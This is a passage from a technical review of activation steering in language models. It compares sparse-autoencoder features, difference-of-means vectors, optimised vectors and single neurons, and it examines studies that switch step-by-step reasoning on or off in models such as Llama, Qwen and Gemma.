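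Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because activations can be much longer in one model or layer than in another. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamp values from 100 to 575, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses a fixed strength of 5, but the larger values don't necessarily mean stronger steering. Arad and colleagues set the strength as a multiple of the activation of the strongest feature active at the time. Strength can also be expressed as a share of the activation's typical length. If activations are typically 200 long, a relative strength of 0.5 means adding a vector of length 100.

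Steering too strongly damages the text. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) steered GPT-2 small, an old, very small model, towards positive sentiment. It measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model.

| Strength | Positive replies to neutral prompts | Positive replies to negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
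| 0.1 | 72.1% | 35.5% | 27.3 |
| 0.6 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 33.8 |
| 1.5 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 85.8 |
| 2.1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 125.8 |

Raising the strength from 0.6 to 2.1 made about 1% more of the replies positive and nearly quadrupled the perplexity. A researcher who tested only one strength might misjudge the feature, concluding that it ruins the model at the highest strength or is a weak switch at the lowest. Steering could disrupt reasoning more easily than sentiment, since one wrong digit makes an answer incorrect even if it still reads well.

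### Difference-of-means vectors

Researchers were steering models before they could take directions from SAEs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both prompts and subtracted one activation from the other to get the steering vector.

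A single pair also differs in accidental ways, such as how common the two words are. Contrastive Activation Addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs:

*v* = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps those that all the pairs share, such as differences in length or in the use of words like "therefore". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that some researchers instead use the main PCA axis of the differences. Contrastive methods work for behaviours as well as topics. In some chat models, for example, researchers have found a single direction that strongly influences refusal.

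A steering vector built from several SAE features is often a sparse version of the difference of means. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* compares average feature strengths in two languages, keeps the features that differ most, and adds up their decoder directions, weighted by the difference. If the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly and the method kept every feature, the result would equal the difference between the two languages' mean activations. Dropping features therefore helps only if it removes more of the accidental differences than of the intended one.

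*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features and found that steering didn't improve steadily with any of them as more features were added. Beyond some point, features with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

The ranking formula can also introduce a bias toward features with weaker activations. One baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* divides the difference between a feature's average activations on two sets of texts by the sum of the two variances. If a feature averages 2 on one set and 1 on the other, with a variance of 0.5 in each, it scores 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. A feature with the same pattern at ten times the strength has averages of 20 and 10 and variances of 50, so it scores 10/100 = 0.1. Cohen's *d*, which divides by the standard deviation,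 would rank the two equally.

A widely discussed result from late 2026 shows how a contrastive direction can improve maths scores without necessarily improving the maths. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small Qwen model much better at maths by editing its weights directly, without training. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. To see why, suppose the edit adds *vs*ᵀ to a weight matrix *W*, where *v* is the direction and *s* is a second vector. For an input *a*, the output becomes

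(*W* + *vs*ᵀ)*a* = *Wa* + (*s*·*a*)*v*

The model adds *v* with strength *s*·*a*. The small model often got stuck repeating itself, so GPT-6 Astra built the direction from short texts with and without repetition. A model that stops repeating itself will finish more problems and score better, even if it is no better at any single step.

### Vectors found by gradient descent

Instead of comparing activations, a researcher can start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it until it produces the desired output. The adjustment uses gradient descent, the same method that trains the model, but changes only the vector. A typical objective has the form

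loss = −log P(desired reply, given the prompt and *v*) + penalty

where the penalty discourages unwanted changes to the model's predictions. According to Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, vectors found this way steer better than difference-of-means vectors and do less damage to the quality of the text.

The optimisation can also find vectors whose effects aren't linear. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. If its effect were linear, a stronger push would produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task instead of combining their effects.

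Hewitt deliberately built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that a typical decoder direction does. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but sees no reason to consider SAE directions or differences of means more natural than optimised vectors. Researchers who find that steering with a feature triggers reasoning at one strength should therefore test other strengths too.

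A gradient-optimised vector is also weak evidence about how a model normally reasons. If it makes the model solve more problems, that shows the later layers can use it, but the model may never produce anything like it by itself. An SAE direction at least comes from patterns in real activations.

### AxBench

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept. Its SAE tests used 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a concept and a matching feature, from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of features. The model had to follow ordinary instructions, such as writing a poem, while being steered towards a concept, such as baseball.

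Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. A reply with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A fluent reply that follows the instruction but leaves out baseball scores 0.

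| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (small trained change to weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

SAEs did worse than even the difference of means, though only slightly at layer 31. Both trailed the methods that trained something for each concept by much wider margins. Prompting did best, but Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison slightly unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

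### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had picked the wrong features because it chose them by descriptions of what activates them, rather than by how steering with them changes the model's output.

One of their examples is a feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that detects the word "primary". At moderate strengths it had no clear effect on a story, but at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature, from layer 22, promotes the word "hair" rather than detecting it. The model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair at a suitable strength, but repeated "hair" when the strength was too high.

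To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues use the logit lens to list the 20 words that a feature should promote. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without the feature turned up. In each run, they take the highest-ranked of the 20 words and calculate

*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is *P* with steering minus *P* without it. For the "hair" feature it was 0.81, and for the "primary" feature it was 0.000005. The test needs only one extra run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

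In the random sample, features with high output scores were better at making the model write the words on their lists. Without filtering, a continuation of up to 20 tokens contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed words on average. With only the features that scored at least 0.9, it contained 1.1 to 1.4. Keeping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success use the same word lists.

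AxBench is a more independent test. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.1, SAEs scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They reached about 87% of ReFT-r1's score at layer 20 and beat it at layer 31, but still scored well below LoReFT and prompting.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but selecting features explains only part of it. When they repeated the SAE test without filtering, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. These scores were already higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they had sampled different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Filtering then raised the layer 20 score by 86% and the layer 31 score by 21%.

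When the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the test. The filtered SAEs were therefore tested only on concepts with a good feature, while the other methods were tested on every concept. The result shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well, which is more useful to someone who can choose among them than to someone who needs a switch for one particular skill.

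Like other methods based on promoted words, the output score works better for a feature that makes the model write "wait" than for one that helps it carry digits. For skill features, a better version of the test would measure the effect on the skill itself, such as the share of planted errors the model corrects.

Later evidence supports the general advice to test a feature's effect. In 2026, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features all looked like they could represent "blue". The researchers chose the groups for this property, so the examples don't show how often similar-looking features differ in their effects.

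### The comparison in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen instead looked for good features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and tested how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped features with very low output scores and tags that were rare, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

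They also gave each feature its own strength. They said AxBench had used one strength for all features, which would be too strong for some and too weak for others. With these changes, SAEs scored close to LoRA on AxBench but still below prompting. As with Arad and colleagues, the features were the best of a large set, and the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results also complicate the case against choosing features by what activates them. When they left out the output score and chose features only by their match with the tags, the features still steered surprisingly well towards the tagged subjects. Carefully matching features to human labels may therefore avoid many of the failures that come from automatic descriptions.

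Combining SAEs with gradient descent can improve steering further. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered replies towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. Optimising sparse features gave the best AxBench-style score on five of the six levels. On "understand", it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for optimising an ordinary vector and 0.752 for Contrastive Activation Addition, so most of the gain over Contrastive Activation Addition came from the optimisation rather than the sparse features.

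*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, from November 2026, concludes that SAE steering is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings, so it uses a difference of means instead. That conclusion seems fair for bringing a subject into a reply, where well-chosen SAE features can compete with some trained methods but prompting usually works better. In separate work, researchers have compared SAE vectors with other vectors for starting step-by-step reasoning, which AxBench does not test.

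### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

SAEs became popular largely because individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be useful. Several studies from late 2026 dispute this and suggest a source of steering vectors that needs no training.

Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation:

MLP output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

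Here *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* is its output vector. The sum resembles an SAE's decoder, but it is exactly what the model computes, so there is no reconstruction error. The vectors also don't depend on the random seed used to train an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because the model itself adds the vector in contexts that activate the neuron.

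This is only useful if the neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of Goodfire, examined the positive and negative halves of each neuron's activations separately in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

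*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested a larger Qwen model more systematically. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had separately found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

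*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

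Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using each neuron's description, the passages that activated it most and the words it promoted. The output vectors of these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons did less well at detecting harmful text. They beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

An anonymous project, the *Neuron Persona Library*, tested the effect of very strong steering with single neurons. It steered Qwen3-8B with each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons, up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" The added vector was 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical activation, probably far more than one neuron contributes in normal use. The model said it was someone or something other than an AI in about 4% of replies, in one case a smallpox virus. Another 4% of replies were off topic. The project used only one prompt, and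 a language model labelled the replies.

The evidence that neurons are sparse may not hold equally for all models. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, in which only selected parts of the network process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many for each token, which would leave a person with a lot to read even if each neuron is readable.

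These results weaken the argument that researchers need to train an SAE to find meaningful directions. Anyone who steers with an SAE feature should compare it with the best-matching neuron as well as with a difference of means. An SAE may still be worth training when a skill involves many parts of the model, because a feature in the residual stream can combine the output of many neurons and of attention, while a neuron's vector comes from a single MLP layer.

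Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. If starting to reason is similar, many neurons may each push the model a little towards working in steps. Adding one neuron's vector at high strength could then start the reasoning, even though switching that neuron off would change almost nothing.

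## Turning step-by-step reasoning on and off with a few features

In a paper first titled *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, He and colleagues tried to turn step-by-step reasoning on and off. When they raised certain features, models told to give only an answer worked through the problem first. When they suppressed a larger set of features, a model told to reason got most of its answers wrong.

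### Finding the features

The researchers gave each model 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with two different prompts. The direct prompt asked for the answer without explanations, and the reasoning prompt asked the model to think step by step. They recorded how strong each SAE feature was when the model was about to write its first token, and calculated

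difference = mean strength with the reasoning prompt − mean strength with the direct prompt

The features with the largest differences, positive or negative, became candidates. The problems are the same with both prompts, and the model hasn't written any reasoning words yet. But the prompts differ, so a feature that only detects the words "step by step" could still become a candidate.

Next, the researchers steered with one candidate at a time on separate training problems and kept the features that consistently helped. To steer, they increased the encoder's reading *a* before the SAE decides which features are active:

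*a′* = *a* + *α* × (average size of *a*)

If a feature's readings have an average size of 0.2 and *α* is 15, steering adds 3. A reading of −0.5, which would normally leave the feature inactive, becomes 2.5. The researchers added only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the model's activation. They did this only at the first generated token.

### Switching reasoning on

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems for six instruction-following models, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

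| Model | Features raised | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
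| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

These are very large effects for a change at a single token. The two Llama models needed only one feature, while the others needed more. Steering worked in the Qwen models even though their direct prompt contained a marker meant to turn off thinking.

Raising random features doesn't have this effect. When He and colleagues tried it in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 26.1% over ten runs, close to the 24.5% without steering. Raising the feature they had selected while also using the reasoning prompt increased accuracy only from 79.3% to 84.1%, perhaps because the prompt had already started the reasoning.

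The features also have some use outside arithmetic. The researchers used the same features and strengths on a logic task from Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult tasks for language models. In this task, the model must work out the order of three objects from a few clues. Steering raised the scores of five of the six models by 5 to 27 percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which already scored 94% with the direct prompt.

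Steering gave no consistent benefit on GPQA Diamond. Two models gained 1 to 3 points and four lost between 0.5 and 9 points. He and colleagues suggest that these science questions depend less on step-by-step reasoning, because the reasoning prompt didn't help either. It lowered the scores of all six models, in most cases to below the 25% expected from guessing.

A limit on answer length probably explains part of this. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen3 4B's GPQA answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, so nearly all seem to have stopped at about the same length, many presumably before reaching an answer. He and colleagues also tested the Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained to reason, whose GPQA answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. Steering raised that model's score from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it scored when reasoning normally. Reasoning may therefore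 improve GPQA scores when the model has room to finish.

The same limit may have affected GSM8K. Qwen3 4B scored only 61.1% with the reasoning prompt, which is suspiciously low for grade-school problems, and its answers averaged 421 tokens. Steered answers were much shorter, so a limit would have cut off fewer of them and made steering look closer to the reasoning prompt than it is.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

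In Llama 3.1 8B, steering increased the average answer length from 17 to 83 tokens. That is enough for a short worked solution to a typical GSM8K problem, so the written steps could account for the whole gain.

The timing also suggests that the feature doesn't do the arithmetic. Without steering, its activity peaks early in the answer and then falls quickly. With steering, the researchers raise it once and don't adjust it again while the model adds and multiplies. Among answers to the same prompt, the feature's strength barely correlated with whether the answer was correct. He and colleagues describe the feature as a sign that the model is in a reasoning mode, rather than a measure of how well it reasons.

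The feature is also a weak sign of whether the model is in reasoning mode. The researchers recorded its highest strength in the first 20 tokens for 200 problems with each prompt. This value averaged 0.10 with the reasoning prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt, and its correlation with the choice of prompt was 0.14. The standard deviation with the reasoning prompt was 0.41, four times the average, which suggests that the feature was inactive or nearly inactive in most of those answers. The reasoning prompt must usually have started the reasoning in some other way. Raising the feature is enough to start reasoning in many cases, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

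### Comparison with a difference of means

He and colleagues also tried the difference of means between the two prompts, which they call a dense direction. They measured it at the last token of each prompt and added it at the first generated token. The table shows accuracy with the direct prompt.

| Model | Benchmark | No steering | Difference of means | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 24.5% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
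| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 50.8% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 34.5% | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | BBH | 83.2% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 8.4% | 16.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | BBH | 59.6% | 59.6% | 65.6% |

The researchers conclude that the dense direction mixes reasoning with formatting and other effects of the prompt, and that the SAE separates them. This may be right, but the SAE features also had an advantage because the researchers tried many and kept those that worked. For the difference of means, they had one vector and could tune only its strength. On GSM8K, the dense vector came close in one model, the same one where a single SAE feature was enough.

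Later work suggests that the dense vector's failure in Qwen3 4B had more to do with how the researchers built and applied it than with its being dense. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied hybrid models, which can either think at length or answer without thinking. They averaged each model's activations over all generated tokens in each mode, took the difference between the two averages, and added it at every generated token in the non-thinking mode. On competition maths, this closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes in each of three models, including Qwen3 4B. So a dense direction can switch on reasoning in that model, at least when it is added throughout the answer.

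### What activates the feature

In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues checked whether their feature responds only to the phrase "step by step". It also responded to prompts that asked the model to think carefully, solve the problem carefully or explain how it got the answer, and some of these activated it more strongly than the original reasoning prompt.

They then wrote a pseudo-reasoning prompt that asked the model to restate the problem in a step-by-step format with words such as "First" and "Therefore", do no calculations, and then give the answer. The feature was even less active with this prompt than with the direct prompt. This is evidence that the feature doesn't simply respond to words typical of reasoning. Ma and colleagues had found that inserting a few such words is enough to activate many supposed reasoning features.

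He and colleagues conclude that the feature is linked to reasoning computation instead of surface formatting. The control makes it unlikely that the feature simply detects step words. But the pseudo-reasoning prompt also forbids the model from starting a worked solution, which changes how the answer is likely to open. A feature that prepares the model to write "Let's solve this" would be inactive when the model is about to restate the problem, even if the feature played no part in solving the problem.

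The candidates also depend a good deal on the dataset. The researchers repeated the search on GPQA and BBH and compared the top 25 features from each dataset. They report the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

- GSM8K and GPQA: 0.11, or 5 shared features
- GSM8K and BBH: 0.09, or 4 shared features
- GPQA and BBH: 0.28, or 11 shared features

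Two random lists of features would probably share none, so these lists have some common content. But if one general feature controlled reasoning, we might expect them to agree more. Still, steering with a feature found using GPQA also improved results on GSM8K and BBH. Different features can apparently start the same behaviour, perhaps because many of them make a worked solution more likely.

### Switching reasoning off

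For the opposite test, He and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B the reasoning prompt and suppressed the top 25 features in one layer. The table compares the results with the model's scores for the direct prompt.

| Benchmark | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt, features suppressed | Length before and after suppression (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.5% | 61.1% | 12.1% | 421 → 479 |
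| BBH | 83.2% | 98.8% | 62.8% | 458 → 401 |
| GPQA | 32.8% | 18.8% | 21.7% | 510 → 476 |

He and colleagues take the large drops on GSM8K and BBH as evidence that the features contribute to reliable reasoning. They also point out that long answers alone are not enough for accuracy.

But the model kept writing after the intervention and scored far below 34.5% on GSM8K. If the intervention had turned reasoning off by making the model answer directly, its answers should have become short and its score should have been near 34.5%. Either the features help carry out the reasoning, or suppressing them damages the model in a way that has little to do with reasoning.

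The researchers also tested different switches for turning reasoning on and off. They turned it on in Qwen3 4B by raising five features at one token, and turned it off by suppressing 25 features at every token, including the tokens of the problem. The SAE has 192 features active on each token, so removing up to 25 of them could take away a noticeable part of the activation. The researchers also adjusted the suppression strength for each dataset, but used the same strength for switching on across datasets.

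The obvious control would be to suppress 25 other features that are about equally active, changing the activations by the same total amount. If GSM8K accuracy stayed near 61%, the drop to 12.1% would be specific to the chosen features. The paper's appendix has a random-feature control for switching reasoning on, but not for suppressing it.

Some of the lost accuracy on GSM8K might come from unfinished solutions. If answers were limited to about 510 tokens, an average of 479 means that many answers generated under suppression reached the limit. BBH answers could be much longer, so the same limit can't explain the drop there.

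A similar experiment shows why long answers are hard to interpret. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed each of the three most active features in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Suppressing one of them made the output 454% longer and more repetitive, and lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total) fell by 63%. The model wrote more phrases like "wait" and "let me think", but never gave its answer in the required format. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra text as the model compensating for lost reasoning. The model could equally have been stuck in a loop because the intervention damaged its ability to write.

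Liu and Honavar ran the kind of control that is missing here. They further trained hybrid models in the non-thinking mode, which shifted the models' activations towards the thinking mode. When they reversed the shift in nine versions that had improved, the models lost 54.5% of their accuracy gain on average. A matched change in a random direction made almost no difference. In two other versions, training had shifted the activations the opposite way and lowered accuracy. Reversing that shift raised accuracy again, which general damage would not do. These results show that moving a model away from its thinking mode can lower accuracy for more specific reasons than damage. They don't show that He and colleagues' 25 features are necessary, because they concern gains from training.

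### Steering compared with a guiding word

He et al. examined how steering changes the first word of an answer. With the direct prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first tokens included "$", "16" and "12", which begin an immediate answer. When they raised the feature, the most likely token became "Let". Since "Let" leads more naturally into a worked solution than a bare number, the feature might produce step-by-step reasoning just by changing this first word.

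The effect of timing fits this explanation. Raising the single feature lost most of its effect as soon as the researchers delayed the intervention past the first token. The effect of raising ten features together weakened more gradually with delay, so those features may do more than choose the first word, although they could also be inserting similar words later.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared steering directly with adding a word. The experiments used the base models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with one SAE feature for each. Xie found that steering at a constant high strength produced text like "Since Since Since". To avoid this, Xie made the strength fall with each generated token *t*:

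*α*ₜ = *α* / (1 + *ωt*)^k

With *α* = 400, *ω* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, about 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth, so almost all of the push comes at the beginning. The table shows accuracy on four sets of maths word problems.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No steering | 5.8% | 49.1% | 56.3% | 39.6% |
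| | Add "Since" | 16.4% | 53.0% | 66.8% | 42.7% |
| | Steer with one feature | 16.8% | 52.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| | Eight worked examples | 27.2% | 60.9% | 79.6% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 22.3% | 72.7% | 80.2% | 64.7% |
| | Add "to" | 48.7% | 73.5% | 81.6% | 67.5% |
| | Steer with one feature | 49.1% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 68.6% |
| | Eight worked examples | 69.6% | 82.3% | 94.7% | 80.6% |

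Accuracy with steering and accuracy with the added word never differed by more than about one point, even where both methods more than doubled it. Eight matches this close would be quite a coincidence if the methods worked differently, though similar scores don't prove that they solved the same problems in the same way. Steering with a difference of means gave similar results. In Gemma 2 9B, it made answers begin with "First" and scored 53.4% on GSM8K, compared with 53.9% for adding "First" by hand. Both kinds of steering scored well below a prompt with eight worked examples.

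### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, showed how much the first two tokens of an answer alone can affect the rest. They supplied these tokens to a base model and let it continue. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data is public, the first token was a full stop with a blank line, and the second was "Okay". They compared the results with those of a version of Olmo trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers.

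| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with the opening | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| AMC 2023 (maths competition) | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

The opening matched or beat RL on three of the five benchmarks but scored lower than RL on the two maths competitions. In Qwen3 14B, starting the response with "Alright," raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as RL. Olmo already had most of the ability it needed, since it solved 94% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without the opening.

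The researchers found these openings without using correct answers. They took 20 openings the model was fairly likely to write, sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most. Random pairs of tokens didn't help and scored between 27% and 42% on MATH-500.

Extra length doesn't fully explain the gain either. The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's average answer from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to answers twice that long and did worse than no opening. When the researchers cut off every answer at the same length, "Okay" still helped at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. He and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for their features.

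Wang and colleagues also had each version of Olmo continue answers that the other had started. The base model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when continuing the RL-trained model's openings, while the RL-trained model scored only 43.7% when continuing the base model's. In this case, nearly all of the benefit of RL came from how the answer began.

To find out why "Okay" works, the researchers looked at Olmo's training data, where 83% of the artificial reasoning texts in a late stage of training begin with that word. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in this data and repeated that stage. The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", while a model trained on the original data scored 2.4% with the same opening. The retrained model still scored 38.3% with "Okay", because it had learned that association earlier in training. These scores are lower because the researchers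 used a tenth of the usual data for this stage. The word's meaning evidently matters less than the kind of text that has followed it in training.

Opening with "Okay" also made Olmo's activations more like those on reasoning texts from its training data. When the researchers inserted the word at the start of the first or second paragraph, this shift lasted for at least 128 tokens, and accuracy was about 70%. When they inserted it at the start of the third paragraph or later, the shift was brief and accuracy fell below the 38% the model reached without the word. The feature from He and colleagues also works best near the start, so both results may reflect how early in a response the kind of answer becomes fixed.

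### Does the feature do more than choose an opening?

Wang and colleagues' results don't directly explain He and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues mostly studied base models with prompts that already asked for step-by-step solutions, but He and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with prompts that forbade explanations. Wang and colleagues also found no effective opening for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored at most 2% with every opening they tried under their main prompt.

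The instruction-tuned version does respond to how its answer begins. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for that Llama model and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer at a time. A vector in the last layer can only change which tokens the model writes, because no later layer processes it. In Llama it mainly promoted "Step" as the first token, and in Qwen it promoted "To". Starting Qwen's answers with "To", without the vector, gave about 75% of the vector's improvement. Starting Llama's answers with "Step" also helped, and it beat the vector when the model always chose its most likely token.

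Vectors in earlier layers seem to do more than those in the last layer. The Qwen vector one layer before the last raised accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. It promoted "To" and also made words such as "calculations" more likely later in the answer, where the model might otherwise have moved on to its solution. But Sinii et al. added their vectors at every token, so the vectors could influence the whole answer, while He et al. raised their feature only once.

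A single intervention could still affect later text in two ways. It changes the first word, and it changes the activations in the remaining layers at that position, which the model can use through attention when it generates later tokens. He et al. raised the Llama 3.1 8B feature in layer 19, so several later layers could carry this second effect.

Two further experiments, neither reported by He and colleagues, could separate these effects. The first would start the answer with "Let" without changing the feature. If accuracy rose to about 73%, the choice of opening would explain the result. The second would raise the feature but force the model to begin with the token it would have produced without steering. If accuracy still rose well above 24.5%, the feature would be affecting more than the choice of first token.

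Until someone tests this further, the simplest explanation is that the feature starts a worked solution by making an opening like "Let" more likely. The feature would still be a useful switch for step-by-step reasoning, but a user who can edit the start of the answer might get the same result without an SAE.

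## Triggering individual reasoning steps at chosen moments

A feature that starts a worked solution can take effect at the first token. But solving a problem also takes the right steps along the way, such as checking an odd-looking result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. A switch for one of these steps needs a direction that triggers it and a rule for when to apply that direction.

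Steering with one feature at every token, rather than at chosen moments, has brought only small gains. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features whose activity differed most between a verbal and a symbolic version of the same solution. They added one of these features throughout the answer. Across three models and four sets of maths problems, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +4.8 percentage points.

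### Sorting reasoning into a few kinds of step

Venhoff and colleagues wanted to know what a reasoning model learns that its base model lacks. They tried to recreate the reasoning model's performance by steering the base model at selected moments. To do this, they first needed a list of the steps that make up reasoning.

For each reasoning model, they collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on questions from many subjects and averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained a TopK SAE on these averages, with at most three features active per sentence. The SAEs they chose had only 5 to 15 features, so each one effectively sorted sentences into categories. OpenAI's o4-mini named each category after reading examples from it. The categories for the smallest model included "algebraic manipulation steps", "answer declarations" and "legal findings and conclusions".

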